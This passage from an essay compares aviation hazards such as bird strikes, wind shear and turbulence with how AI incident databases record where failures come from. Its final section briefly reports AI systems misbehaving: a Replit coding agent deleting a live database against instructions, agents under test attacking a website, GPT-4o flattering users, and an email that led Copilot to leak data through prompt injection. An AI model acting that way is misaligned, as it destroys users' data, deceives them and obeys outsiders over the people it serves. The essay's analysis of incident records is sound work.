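Birds are scarcer at greater heights, but strikes there are more likely to cause damage. For commercial aircraft, 29 per cent of the bird strikes at a known height happened above 500 feet, but these accounted for 46 per cent of the damaging strikes. This is probably because aircraft meet different birds higher up, with more geese and fewer swallows.

Kolomiiets (2026) tested this explanation in *Composition or encounter?*, a study of 354,564 reports from the same database, by comparing high and low strikes on the same species. If larger birds were the whole explanation, the difference in damage should have disappeared, but it became slightly larger. In 22 of the 23 species with enough reports, a strike above 500 feet was more likely to do damage. The median odds ratio was 3.6, so for a typical species the odds of damage were 3.6 times as high above 500 feet as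 below.

Speed is one possible reason. Aircraft usually fly faster away from the runway, and collision energy rises with the square of the speed, so an aircraft flying at 250 knots hits a bird with nearly four times the energy of one flying at 130. The other possible reason is reporting. Airport staff can find the remains of a bird that an aircraft hit harmlessly over the runway, but nobody is likely to find one that fell into a field ten miles away. If harmless high strikes go unrecorded, high strikes will look more dangerous than they are. Kolomiiets concludes that voluntary reports cannot settle which explanation is right.

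If speed explains the damage, flying more slowly through heights where birds are common would reduce it. If harmless strikes are going unreported, the risk per strike is lower than it looks and slowing down would achieve less. But missing reports of harmless strikes would not explain why the number of damaging strikes per movement above 1,500 feet has gone up.

An airport manager can do little about a flock at 3,000 feet, and the law limits what anyone else can do. About 90 per cent of bird strikes involve species that the federal Migratory Bird Treaty Act protects. Other parties still have some options. The FAA wants municipalities to keep landfills and other things that attract birds at least five miles from airports. It also wants air traffic controllers to use bird radar and migration forecasts, and manufacturers to develop lights that help birds notice an aircraft in time. The FAA describes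 these last measures as long-term goals, so we do not yet know how much they could lower the demand rate.

Helicopters are more exposed away from airports, and about 75 per cent of their strikes happen en route. In April 2025, a sightseeing helicopter crashed into the Hudson River in New York and killed six people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found the remains of several geese on the wreckage, as the Associated Press reported in *An NYC helicopter that crashed and killed 6 last year shows signs* (2026). The remains are evidence of a strike, but they do not by themselves establish why the helicopter broke up or whether a different design would have survived.

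### What an engine has to withstand

Nobody can clear the sky of birds, so regulators require manufacturers to limit the damage from bird strikes. To get a new engine approved in the US, the manufacturer must show that the engine keeps producing usable thrust after taking in smaller birds of the kind an aircraft might meet in a flock, and that it shuts down safely if a single large bird stops it. The test birds for engines and airframe parts weigh from 1.1 to 3.6 kilograms, depending on the component and the type of aircraft.

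A safe engine shutdown is acceptable because an airliner can fly on its remaining engine, so a bird that stops one engine usually causes nothing worse than an emergency landing. But the certificate only covers birds up to a certain weight and number, and does not account for how often aircraft will meet heavier ones. Nine of the large species in the FAA's comparison weigh 3.6 kilograms or more on average, and the populations of all nine have grown. A test that was demanding enough when regulators chose it may now cover a smaller share of the birds that aircraft meet.

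Flocks also undermine the assumption that another engine will still be working, because a flock can hit both engines at once, just as a flood can disable a pump and its backup. Of the 5,522 bird strikes in the FAA's database that damaged an engine, 182, or about one in 30, damaged more than one.

Changes in aircraft design have made airlines more exposed to wildlife strikes. The share of US turbine-powered transport aircraft with three or four engines fell from 94 per cent in 1965 to 3 per cent in 2022. Newer engines are more powerful and reliable, and having two is enough to cope with most failures. They are also quieter, which the FAA believes makes birds less able to detect and avoid an approaching jet. If so, engine designers have unintentionally raised the demand rate of a hazard that starts outside the aircraft.

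### US Airways Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York with 155 people on board. At 2,900 feet it flew into a flock of Canada geese, and birds went into both engines. The crew could not reach an airport and landed in the Hudson River. Everybody survived, but the aircraft was damaged beyond repair.

The strike was outside the engines' design conditions. The thrust standard covers birds smaller than Canada geese, so it did not require the engines to keep working after this strike. The safe-shutdown standard relies on the aircraft having another engine to fly on, but this aircraft lost both and did not have enough thrust to stay in the air. Wildlife management at LaGuardia could not have helped much either, because the geese were well above the heights where airport programmes have an effect.

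The passengers survived the loss of both engines because the aircraft could still glide, the crew flew it well, and there was a long stretch of open water within reach. In the terms used earlier, limiting vulnerability had failed as a defence, and low severity made up for it. A safety case that did not look past the loss of both engines would have missed this.

In August 2019, a Russian Airbus A321 with 234 people on board sucked gulls into both engines during take-off from Zhukovsky, near Moscow. It came down in a cornfield, and again nobody died. These two cases don't show that a double engine failure is usually survivable, because both crews found somewhere to land and two cases are far too few to give a survival rate.

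### Bird strikes that set off something else

A bird can bring down an airliner without stopping an engine. In March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. False readings from a sensor that measures the angle of the wing to the airflow had forced the aircraft into a steep dive. In its response to the Ethiopian investigation, the NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane.

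Even if the NTSB is right that a bird damaged the vane, that was a small fault for a large aircraft. It became fatal because of how the aircraft was designed to react to the vane's readings, and an engineer could have changed that design without knowing anything about birds.

The crash of Jeju Air Flight 2216 raises the same issue with a different kind of removable hazard. On 29 December 2024, a Boeing 737-800 was approaching Muan International Airport in South Korea when Baikal teal, a kind of duck, went into both engines. The aircraft landed with its landing gear up, skidded off the runway, hit a concrete structure and burst into flames. Of the 181 people on board, 179 died.

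The structure held the antennas of the localizer, a radio system that helps pilots line up with the runway. Many experts think the structure should have been made of materials that break easily, according to *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026), an Associated Press story published by the US radio station 95.5 WSB. The antennas had to be near the end of the runway, but they did not need a concrete base.

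The ducks and the concrete call for different kinds of argument. Muan airport could reduce the number of birds near its runways but could not eliminate them, so some strikes would still happen. People had built the concrete and could have replaced it. The case for replacing it did not depend on birds, since aircraft also leave runways because of ice, failed brakes or pilots touching down too late, and a structure that gave way would have made all of these accidents less dangerous.

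We do not know how many people a breakable structure would have saved. The aircraft was moving fast without its wheels down, and other things had already gone wrong. In 2025, South Korean investigators planned to announce initial findings that the pilots shut down the less damaged engine just before the crash-landing. Both flight recorders stopped about four minutes before the impact, which makes the sequence of events harder to reconstruct. As of late August 2026, the authorities had not announced a formal cause.

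The criminal investigation has so far concentrated on what officials said afterwards. In August 2026, police referred seven transport ministry officials to prosecutors, asking for charges of falsifying official documents. The officials had helped produce press statements that the localizer met the regulations. According to 서울신문's *무안공항 로컬라이저 규정 위반 알고도 ‘문제없다’…국토부 공무원 7명 송치* (2026), police say this was untrue and the officials knew it. If convicted, they face up to seven years in prison.

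None of those charges concerns the crash itself. *600일 기다렸는데… 무안참사 첫 송치는 허위 보도자료 작성 국토부 공무원* (안, 2026), in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, noted that 604 days had passed without police referring anyone to prosecutors over the cause of the crash. They were still investigating nearly 70 other people, including some who had installed the localizer or run the airport.

The FAA calls the crash the worst wildlife-related accident in aviation. That fairly describes how it began, but the category is based on the trigger and leaves out the concrete beyond the end of the runway. Someone who read only the category would look for ways to keep ducks away from runways, which would be worth doing, but might never check for obstacles past the runway's end.

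The South Korean government's response has gone beyond measures against bird strikes. In November 2026, it announced a new organisation dedicated to airport safety and the merger of air traffic control functions previously spread across regional offices, according to 이데일리's *국토부, 공항안전 전담조직 신설…12·29 여객기 참사 후속조치* (2026).

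## What do weather-related accidents show about hazards that stay?

Airlines cannot prevent thunderstorms, just as airports cannot stop geese from migrating. They can try to avoid dangerous weather, which lowers the demand rate in the earlier arithmetic. They can also help aircraft and crews withstand it, which lowers vulnerability, or protect the people on board during turbulence, which lowers severity.

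Wind shear, a sudden change in the wind over a short distance, killed hundreds of people in US airline accidents near airports between 1975 and 1994. Airlines have since almost eliminated these accidents. Turbulence hardly ever destroys an airliner, but it still injures people every year.

### How wind shear brought down airliners

The most dangerous wind shear comes from microbursts, in which air plunges out of a storm cloud, hits the ground and spreads out in all directions. An aircraft landing through a microburst first meets a headwind, which gives it extra lift. It then meets sinking air and a tailwind, so it loses airspeed when it most needs to climb. *Wind-Shear System Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Hallowell and Cho, 2010) puts the outflow at 15 to 45 knots in a typical case and over 100 in extreme ones. An airliner approaches the runway at roughly 140 knots, with little height in which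 to recover.

Until the mid-1970s, most researchers believed that such downdraughts weakened before they reached the ground. The storm researcher Theodore Fujita concluded otherwise after studying the crash of an Eastern Airlines jet in New York in 1975. Many scientists doubted him. In *A Very-Good-News Story* (Henson, 2016), one of Fujita's colleagues recalled that in the summer of 1982 the FAA was still not ready to admit that microbursts existed. That July, a microburst forced down a Pan Am jet near New Orleans, killing 153 people.

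On 2 August 1985, Delta Air Lines Flight 191 flew into a microburst while landing at Dallas/Fort Worth, and 137 people died. According to the FAA's *Lockheed L-1011*, the crash showed that many airports had inadequate wind sensors and that crews had not learned enough about microbursts. The last crash of this kind came on 2 July 1994, when USAir Flight 1016 met wind shear in heavy rain at Charlotte, North Carolina. The weather writer Murray describes how the crew tried to escape too late. Of the 57 people on board, 37 died.

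### What airlines and regulators changed

The FAA started a wind-shear training programme in 1987. Pilots learned to look for and avoid shafts of rain and plumes of dust, and they practised climbing out in case they flew into a microburst anyway. In 1990, the FAA required airliners to carry wind-shear equipment. Some of this equipment reacts once the aircraft is in the shear, while forward-looking radar, which the FAA first certified in September 1994, detects it ahead. The FAA also installed Doppler radars, which measure how fast rain and other particles in the air are moving, at 46 airports during the 1990s, and simpler systems at others.

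Avoiding a microburst works much better than trying to withstand one. Hallowell and Cho estimate that an aircraft with only the reactive equipment would recover from about 40 per cent of dangerous encounters. In simulations, forward-looking radar often detects more than 95 per cent of microbursts, although it does less well with those that contain little rain.

A warning also has to reach a crew that knows how to respond. In July 1988, a Doppler radar on trial at Denver detected a microburst over the runway while five airliners were approaching. It was strong enough to take 80 knots off an aircraft's airspeed. The first pilot avoided it, and the other four abandoned their landings and flew out through it (Flight Safety Foundation, 1990). The controllers' message was ambiguous because it combined a microburst alert with clearance to land. Most of the crews already had airline guidance to avoid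 microbursts.

Microbursts still occur near airports. At 18 sites where Hallowell and Cho had a year of radar records, the radars detected at least one microburst within 30 kilometres for between about 2,700 and 21,000 minutes. Most were not over a runway. In *Wind-Shear System Cost Benefit Analysis Update*, Hallowell, Cho and colleagues (2009) calculate that 10,000 minutes in the wider area would mean about 175 minutes a year over the approaches to a typical airport. One year of records cannot show whether microbursts are becoming more or less common, but airliners still have to avoid them.

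### Before and after

Hallowell and colleagues compared wind-shear accidents in 1975–85, before most of these measures, with those in 1995–2007.

| | Accidents, 1975–85 | Accidents, 1995–2007 | Rate per million operations, 1975–85 | Rate per million operations, 1995–2007 | Share of operations at airports with ground detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 13 | 2 | 0.117 | 0.011 | over 85% |
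| Air taxis and similar | 19 | 5 | 0.240 | 0.027 | about half |
| General aviation | 173 | 83 | 0.176 | 0.076 | just over 5% |

The airlines' 13 early accidents killed 400 people, and the two later ones killed nobody. At the early rate, airlines would have had about 21 accidents in the later period, so luck does not plausibly explain why they had only two. NCAR, the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, counts more than 25 years without a US airline crash caused by wind shear.

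Flying became safer in many other ways over these decades, so the fall alone does not prove that the wind-shear measures worked. Airports outside the US provide a rough comparison group, because most of them had no ground detection. There was no such group for bird strikes. Hallowell and colleagues list 14 wind-shear accidents outside the US in 1995–2007, with 211 deaths, when the US had about as much commercial traffic as the rest of the world combined. The list includes a few light aircraft, and countries differ in much more than their radars. But many countries report accidents less thoroughly than the US, so the true difference may be larger.

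Which measure helped most is less clear. Air taxis made only half their flights at protected airports, yet their accident rate fell by 89 per cent, almost as much as the airlines' 91 per cent. This suggests training and awareness mattered a great deal, although five accidents are too few to be sure. A contributor to Air Facts Journal, a magazine for pilots, thinks airline pilots' understanding of wind shear did more than the equipment.

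In Hallowell and colleagues' model, ground detection accounts for a large share of the reduction in wind-shear losses. They estimate that wind-shear accidents would cost $3.0 billion over 2010–32 with no protection, $972 million with training and on-board equipment, and $160 million with the ground systems and their planned upgrades as well. These estimates depend partly on guesses, such as the assumption that pilots recognise half of the microbursts they could see. At a rainy airport, about 80 per cent of microbursts might occur in daylight and cloud or rain would hide half of those, so under this assumption pilots would spot only one microburst in five by eye.

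The FAA commissioned the analysis because the radars were ageing and expensive to maintain. A corrected software error needs little further spending, but microbursts will keep forming as long as there are thunderstorms. If an airport switched off its radar to save money, it should expect some of the accidents to return.

### The same sky in a small aircraft

General aviation has a far higher fatal accident rate than the airlines. Both face the same weather, so much of the difference comes from the aircraft, the training and pilots' decisions about when to fly. Per operation, wind-shear accidents were one and a half times as frequent in general aviation as in airline flying in 1975–85, and seven times as frequent in 1995–2007. Both groups had improved, but the airlines had improved much more.

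Equipment explains part of this. Few private flights use the airports with ground detection, and Hallowell and Cho found in 2010 that no available forward-looking radar was small enough for light aircraft. Small aircraft also have more trouble with gust fronts, the weaker winds that run ahead of a storm, so the same weather more often puts them in conditions they may not withstand.

Safety also depends on the decision to fly. At an airline, a dispatcher on the ground plans and monitors each flight and shares responsibility for it with the captain. A private pilot usually decides alone whether to set off, and may feel pressure to go if family is waiting at the destination. Staying on the ground until a storm has passed is the most reliable way to avoid wind shear, and it requires no radar.

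The accident figures don't show how much each of these influences mattered, because the airlines changed their equipment, training and procedures at about the same time. They do show that the accident rate doesn't depend on the weather alone. The risk is much higher in private flying than on airlines, so an estimate based on one would be badly wrong for the other.

### Turbulence injures people without damaging aircraft

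NTSB's *Preventing Turbulence-Related Injuries in Air Carrier Operations* (2021) attributes 111 (37.6 per cent) of the 295 US airline accidents between 2009 and 2018 at least partly to turbulence. None of the 111 aircraft suffered substantial damage. These events count as accidents because the US definition includes any event on a flight in which somebody is seriously injured, for example a flight attendant who breaks an ankle.

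Turbulence's share of accidents, at 37.6 per cent, was higher than in earlier decades because airlines were having fewer accidents of other types. The NTSB found no obvious trend in turbulence accidents per flight hour between 1989 and 2018.

Turbulence seriously injured 123 people in those ten years, and 97 of them were flight attendants. The NTSB confirmed that 98 of the 123 were not wearing seat belts and that one was, but it had no record for the other 24. Most people on an airliner are passengers in their seats, so if belts made no difference, we would expect many more of the injured to have been wearing them.

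Passengers can stay belted for most of a flight, but flight attendants have to stand to work. Nearly two-fifths of the injured attendants were preparing the cabin for landing. The NTSB concluded that seating them earlier in the descent would reduce injuries, and American Airlines adopted such a rule on 3 June 2026. According to View from the Wing's *American Airlines will make you put laptops away 15 minutes earlier*, attendants now start preparing the cabin at about 18,000 feet instead of 10,000, and sit down by 10,000. The flight attendants' union, APFA, supports the change in *One Month Later* (2026), citing years of the airline's own safety data.

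View from the Wing, a travel blog, objects that the rule could cost the economy up to $2 billion a year. Even if the rule prevented all 20 of the serious crew injuries that US airlines reported in 2024, that would be $100 million per injury. Few regulators would consider a measure that expensive reasonably practicable. But $2 billion is an upper estimate, and it depends heavily on how one values passengers' loss of laptop use for fifteen minutes.

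Better forecasts would have limited benefit, because in 59 of the 111 accidents the pilots already knew there was a risk of turbulence. A forecast may cover a huge area for several hours, and a crew can't keep everyone seated all that time. The NTSB wants more frequent short-term forecasts and wider sharing of pilots' reports, so that crews know more precisely when to act.

### Turbulence in clear air

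About 58 per cent of the accidents involved turbulence from thunderstorms and similar clouds, which pilots can often see on radar. Another 29 per cent involved clear-air turbulence, which commonly forms near the jet stream, where layers of air move at different speeds. Aircraft radar can't detect it because clear air contains no rain or hail to return a measurable echo. The only warning is often a report from an aircraft that has already flown through it.

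Engineers have tried to detect clear-air turbulence with lasers, because air scatters a little light back to the aircraft. *Detecting clear-air turbulence via beam broadening in a Rayleigh-scattering lidar system* (Miller, Lum and colleagues, 2026) reviews these attempts. A system that Boeing and Japan's space agency tested had an average range of 17.5 kilometres, but this fell below 10 kilometres at 40,000 feet, where the air contains fewer of the fine particles the system relied on. A European system that did not need particles reached 10 kilometres, which gives about 40 seconds' warning at cruising speed.

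Miller and colleagues propose measuring how much turbulence spreads the laser beam. One detector would count the light returning near the centre of the image and another the light further out. A larger share in the outer ring would indicate rougher air. In their simulations, this detects moderate turbulence more than 30 kilometres ahead, or about two minutes away. That may be too late to fly around it, but the crew could get people into their seats, so the main benefit would be fewer injuries from the turbulence that aircraft still meet.

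### A hazard that is becoming more common

An operator who estimates the demand rate from past records assumes that the hazard is not changing. For clear-air turbulence, that assumption is probably wrong. Miller and colleagues cite research finding that severe clear-air turbulence at cruising heights increased by 55 per cent over the North Atlantic and 41 per cent over the US after 1979. An average point over the North Atlantic had about 18 hours of it a year in 1979 and 27 by 2020. An airline that still used the 1979 figure would underestimate its exposure there by about a third.

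Researchers calculated these increases from weather data such as wind and temperature, using formulas that predict turbulence, because consistent aircraft measurements do not go back that far. Physicists would expect an increase, since the difference in wind speed between layers of air over the North Atlantic has grown by 15 per cent.

A flat accident record is weak evidence that a hazard is stable. The NTSB found no trend in turbulence accidents, but clear-air turbulence was involved in less than a third of them, so even a 41 per cent increase in it would raise the total by only about a tenth. Nobody could distinguish such a rise from chance when the total varies between 4 and 18 a year. Better forecasting may also have offset some of the rise.

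Recent figures are higher but inconclusive. FAA's *Turbulence* lists 23 serious injuries on US airlines in 2024, the most in any year since 2009, compared with 20 in 2023 and 13 in 2019. These totals are not adjusted for the number of flights. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) attributes 35 of 140 airliner accidents worldwide in 2024 and 26 of 101 in 2025 to turbulence, which was the most common category for the fourth year in a row. In 2026, severe turbulence on an Air India flight from Phuket to New Delhi put 13 passengers and four crew members in hospital, according to McGreal's *'We thought we would die'* (2026).

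### Cause, contributing factor or setting

All these counts depend on how investigators describe the weather's part in an accident. The NTSB records the weather conditions whether or not they mattered, and then tries to determine a probable cause and any contributing factors. If an aircraft's brakes fail on a rainy day and it runs off the runway, the rain is a contributing factor only if the aircraft would have stopped in time on a dry surface. Investigators have to judge what would have happened in better weather, and they may not have enough evidence to do so.

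Hallowell and colleagues counted an accident if the NTSB had listed wind shear, or something closely related such as a microburst, as a cause or a factor. They read the accident descriptions and removed some accidents that involved other kinds of wind. Their selection was more subjective for accidents before 1982, when the NTSB had not yet standardised its records. A year later, Hallowell and Cho wrote that the NTSB had found wind shear to be "the cause" of the 20 airline accidents on the list, which overstates what the investigators had decided.

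One of the 20 is USAir Flight 183, which met severe wind shear at Detroit in June 1984. NTSB (1984) gave the probable cause as poor coordination in the cockpit, which led to the captain's decision to continue an approach into known thunderstorms. Air traffic controllers had also failed to pass on weather information that might have changed the decision. It is equally reasonable to call this a wind-shear accident or a crew error. Someone who saw only one of these labels might just buy a radar or just improve crew training, when the accident gave grounds for both.

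The choice can greatly change the death count. The list includes a Boeing 707 that ran out of fuel and crashed at Cove Neck, New York, in 1990, after wind shear had disrupted its first attempt to land. That crash accounts for 73 of the list's 510 deaths. Totals also vary between sources. NCAR's *Understanding and Detecting Wind Shear* gives 570 US deaths between 1970 and 1994, while Henson gives more than 800 from the 1970s to the 1990s.

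The fall in airline wind-shear accidents is too large for such choices to explain. The Cove Neck crash happened between the two periods in the table, so it does not affect the comparison. Even if half of the 13 early accidents did not belong on the list, the rate would still have fallen by about 80 per cent. Counting both causes and factors also makes the comparison less sensitive to changes in how investigators assign blame. Investigators may have been readier to fault a crew for flying into a microburst once pilots had training on them, but the accident would still be counted as long as the wind was listed as a factor.

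Turbulence counts are even more reliable, because when a jolt throws someone against the ceiling, investigators have little doubt about what happened. The NTSB assigns each accident a single "defining event" for its statistics. Turbulence was the defining event in 109 accidents and played some part in 111.

Broad totals of "weather-related" accidents call for more caution because they combine different kinds of accident. Turbulence played a part in 71 per cent of weather-related US airline accidents from 2000 to 2011, according to Aviation Week's *Tackling Turbulence*, so the airline total consists largely of injuries in the cabin. A total for private flying would include many more wrecked aircraft. Using the two totals to compare the danger from weather would require separating the types of accident and adjusting for the amount of flying. In May 2026, the NTSB made part of this easier by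 letting users of its public accident dashboard filter accidents by investigators' findings as well as by defining event.

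## What do AI incident records say about where failures come from?

AI incident records show many of the ways in which AI systems fail, but they are much less informative about how many failures began outside the system or how many a better design would have prevented. AI failures rarely get the kind of investigation that the NTSB conducts after a US airliner crash, which leads to a published probable cause, so the people who study AI failures work mostly from press reports. Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* points out that outsiders seldom know exactly why a system failed.

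### The main records

The best-known record is the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a non-profit organisation. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event into an incident, defined as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played some part. The database held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). By mid-November the highest incident number was 1828, though the total may be lower because the numbering may have gaps.

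The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that groups news articles into events. As of early December 2026, it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards. The total is much larger partly because the monitor covers more kinds of event. One recent entry, for example, is a Dutch data company's lawsuit against OpenAI over training data.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and narrower record that covers AI agents, which act through tools such as web browsers and email accounts. It contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Only 184 of these events actually harmed someone. Most of the others are weaknesses that researchers found and reported, or attacks they staged as demonstrations.

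### Classifying harm and classifying cause

Suppose one customer loses £500 because a company's chatbot misquoted the refund policy, and another loses £500 to a caller using a cloned voice. The chatbot made a mistake, whereas the voice software did what a criminal wanted. Classifying incidents only by harm would group the two together, even though preventing them takes different measures.

The most careful coding of incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) focused on harm. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, says it coded nearly 300 incidents between 2022 and 2024 and then stopped. Two annotators independently coded each incident for the type of harm, the people affected, the sector and how autonomously the system operated. According to the AIID's *CSETv1 Charts*, an AI harm must be directly linked to an AI system's behaviour.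 The annotators decided whether that link existed, but had no field for why the system behaved as it did. CSET took up that question in a later report, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*.

Pittaras and McGregor designed their Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy to classify the technical causes of AI incidents. In their example, Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The annotator first identifies the system's goal, translation, and looks up earlier incidents with the same goal. The annotator then uses these incidents and expert knowledge to infer the likely method, a neural network, and the likely failures. In this case, the likely failures were too little training data and distributional bias, meaning that the data represented some groups or dialects poorly.

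Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". In the first 12 per cent of the database, about half of the labels were "potential", meaning informed guesses. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists generalisation failure as the most common known cause, with 68 incidents, ahead of unsafe exposure or access with 47 and lack of transparency with 42. In a generalisation failure, the system copes badly with inputs unlike its training data. The label does not show where the failure began, because it involves both an unusual input from outside and the system's inability to handle it.

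The MIT causal taxonomy records which entity caused the harm, whether the harm was intended, and when it occurred. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page covers 988 incidents. It lists AI as the main cause of 699 (71 per cent), a human as the main cause of 281 (28 per cent) and neither for the other 8. It classes 416 (42 per cent) as intentional and 560 (57 per cent) as unintentional, and places 958 (97 per cent) after deployment.

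Some of the 281 "human" incidents began inside the system, because the label covers a developer who chose poor training data as well as a criminal who misused the finished product. Some of the 699 "AI" incidents probably began outside it, for example with an unusual road layout. The 28 per cent is therefore not a reliable measure of the external share. The 97 per cent doesn't show where failures began either, because a flaw introduced in training usually does its harm after release.

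An incident can be intentional without being hostile. An employer who deliberately uses software to dismiss staff, for example, intends the result but is not attacking anything. The taxonomy also sorts incidents by type of risk, and only 283 fall under malicious actors and misuse, so at least 133 of the 416 intentional incidents belong to other risk categories.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to apply the same taxonomy and add severity ratings. It classes about half of all incidents as intentional. MIT reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The tracker also lists model-generated suggestions of possible causes, but the model relies on press reports and cannot supply facts that the reporters didn't have.

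Kumar and colleagues come closest to recording where failures come from. They assign each event to one of eight triggers, including instructions hidden in a document, misuse, the physical environment, and an agent's own action with no adversary. They also record who acted. The agent acted in 380 cases (78 per cent), the AI was the target in 69 (14 per cent), and a person acted on the AI's output in 36 (7 per cent).

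| Scheme | Did the failure begin outside the system? | Could a redesign have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| CSET harm taxonomy | No field | No field |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | No field, though some technical causes suggest an answer | No field, though some technical causes suggest a remedy |
| MIT causal taxonomy | No, because "human" includes both developers and attackers | No field |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | As above, plus possible causes suggested by a model | No field |
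| Agent Incident Registry | Partly, through the trigger | Partly, through fields for safeguards and fixes, which are often empty |

Even the agent registry doesn't cleanly separate external hazards from other causes. Kumar and colleagues count 92 "safety failures", which they define as events without an adversary, so the category could include failures caused by a storm. Another 113 records give the trigger only as "other".

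Proposals for better records have similar gaps. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, found that the basic fields of AIID and AIAAIC, another public collection, include neither cause nor severity, and they propose adding both. But their four causes are misconfiguration, maintenance-prediction errors, security vulnerabilities and human error in design or oversight, none of which covers a storm that cuts the power. A small project's template, *Full description of the incident*, does include weather among the inputs that led to an incident.

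### Two studies that coded failures

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, classified all 874 incidents that AIID held on 13 January 2025. They first interviewed 16 people who build software on existing AI models, and used their concerns to define eight types of failure. Two researchers labelled each incident with one or more types. After practising on 100 incidents, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They labelled the rest in batches of 100, resolving disagreements as they went.

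Unreliable performance was the most common type, at 50.3 per cent of incidents. Harmful, biased or inappropriate output followed at 32.4 per cent, irresponsible or unintended use at 30.9 per cent and malicious use at 27.7 per cent. Incidents had about one and a half labels each on average. The published totals do not show how many incidents had both misuse labels, so the share involving some kind of misuse could be from 31 to 59 per cent.

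That range does not estimate the external share. One of the researchers' typical examples of irresponsible use is an employer who automates layoffs without human oversight, which is an internal failure if that employer is writing the safety case. The eight types also don't include weather or power cuts, so an incident in which low sun blinded a car's camera would probably count as unreliable performance.

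The counts in the small categories depend heavily on what reporters can see. Gao and colleagues attributed only four incidents (0.5 per cent) to the data used to train the original model, yet 96 per cent of the 86 developers they surveyed thought it very or extremely important to check those data. A journalist who sees a chatbot insult somebody usually cannot trace the insult to a training file, though the developers may also worry too much. The researchers note that the database represents the user's view and that data failures are less likely to appear in it.

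Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, had better evidence about causes. They studied 150 incidents with documented root causes in systems that combine several AI components, such as a search tool and a text generator. Of these incidents, 97 came from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies. Two researchers sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciling their codes. They attributed 38 incidents to retrieving information, 31 to generating text, 29 to tools, 28 to coordinating the components and 24 to passing data between them.

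Paul and Nandy left out incidents with external causes, such as cloud outages, unless the system's own design had made the effects worse. This suited their study of how components fail together, but it means that the external share of all failures can't be calculated from their data. Among the failure modes they name, injected instructions and manipulated safety checks account for 12 incidents that probably began with an outsider. Slow tools and changes to a tool's interface account for another 18 that may have begun with another company. The external share of their sample is therefore roughly 8 to 20 per cent.

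The external share before the exclusion depends on how many incidents were removed, which was not reported. It would be 31 to 40 per cent if 50 were removed, and 54 to 60 per cent if 150 were.

The exclusion also distorts the evidence on prevention. The sample includes a cloud outage only if a design weakness amplified it, so every outage in it will appear to be one that a better design could have contained. A developer therefore could not use these incidents to argue that good engineering deals with most external hazards.

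Other studies separate failures in the model from failures outside it. Paul and Nandy cite an analysis of 705 failures reported by users of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models, in which 45.7 per cent came from the environment and infrastructure rather than the model. The share from outside the whole system must be smaller, because a badly configured server, for example, is outside the model but still part of the system of the company that runs it.

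### Sorting five incidents

Origin and removability are separate questions, as explained earlier, so a coder has to answer both. Two careful coders could sort five documented incidents like this:

| Incident | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless bus hits a wall | Outside, not removable | Inside, removable |
| Email makes an assistant leak data | Outside, not removable | Inside, removable |
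| Coding agent deletes a database | Inside, removable | Inside, not removable |
| Voice-changing software in a romance scam | Outside, not removable | Outside, removable |
| Agents under test attack a website | Outside, not removable | Inside, removable |

On 9 November 2026, a driverless bus in Toyooka, Japan, detected a large oncoming vehicle, swerved left and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt, and the city listed the cause as unknown. Coder A traces the crash to the oncoming vehicle because other traffic will always be on the road, while Coder B traces it to the swerve because engineers can change how the bus responds. Both could still be wrong, for example if investigators find a faulty sensor.

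In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out private data without the user clicking on anything in it. Coder A reasons that nobody can stop strangers from sending emails, while Coder B reasons that the assistant should not have obeyed one and that Microsoft could fix the flaw. Kumar and colleagues record the event as a demonstration because they found no evidence of harm to a customer, so a coder who counted only actual harm would leave it out.

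A month later, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. Both coders place the origin inside the system. Coder A calls the failure removable because Replit could deny the agent permission to delete live data. Coder B disagrees because the agent's tendency to disregard instructions would remain and could cause other damage.

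In September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over the romance scam, alleging that they had used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 victims of at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million). Both coders agree that the scam began with criminals. Coder A doubts that the software's maker could have stopped them, since they could have switched to another product, while Coder B thinks the maker could have screened its customers. The software may not have failed at all, because it seems to have worked as its maker intended.

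In late October 2026, AI agents being evaluated by the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Coder A views the incident from Epoch's position, as an outside attack like the one on Hugging Face in July. Coder B views it from the position of Trajectory Labs, which could have kept its agents away from live websites.

The coders agree on the origin of two of the five incidents but disagree about removability in all five. These are hard cases, and other incidents are easier to code. For example, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the model began to flatter users excessively, and few coders would have looked for an origin outside the company.

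Better instructions would settle most of the disagreements. If the coders recorded the trigger and the weakness separately, both coders would write "oncoming vehicle" and "unsafe swerve" for the bus. The disagreement about Epoch would disappear if the instructions named the party whose system is in question. For the Replit agent, the instructions would have to specify whether "removable" refers to the deletion or to the tendency behind it. Only the scam would leave a factual dispute, over whether screening would have worked.

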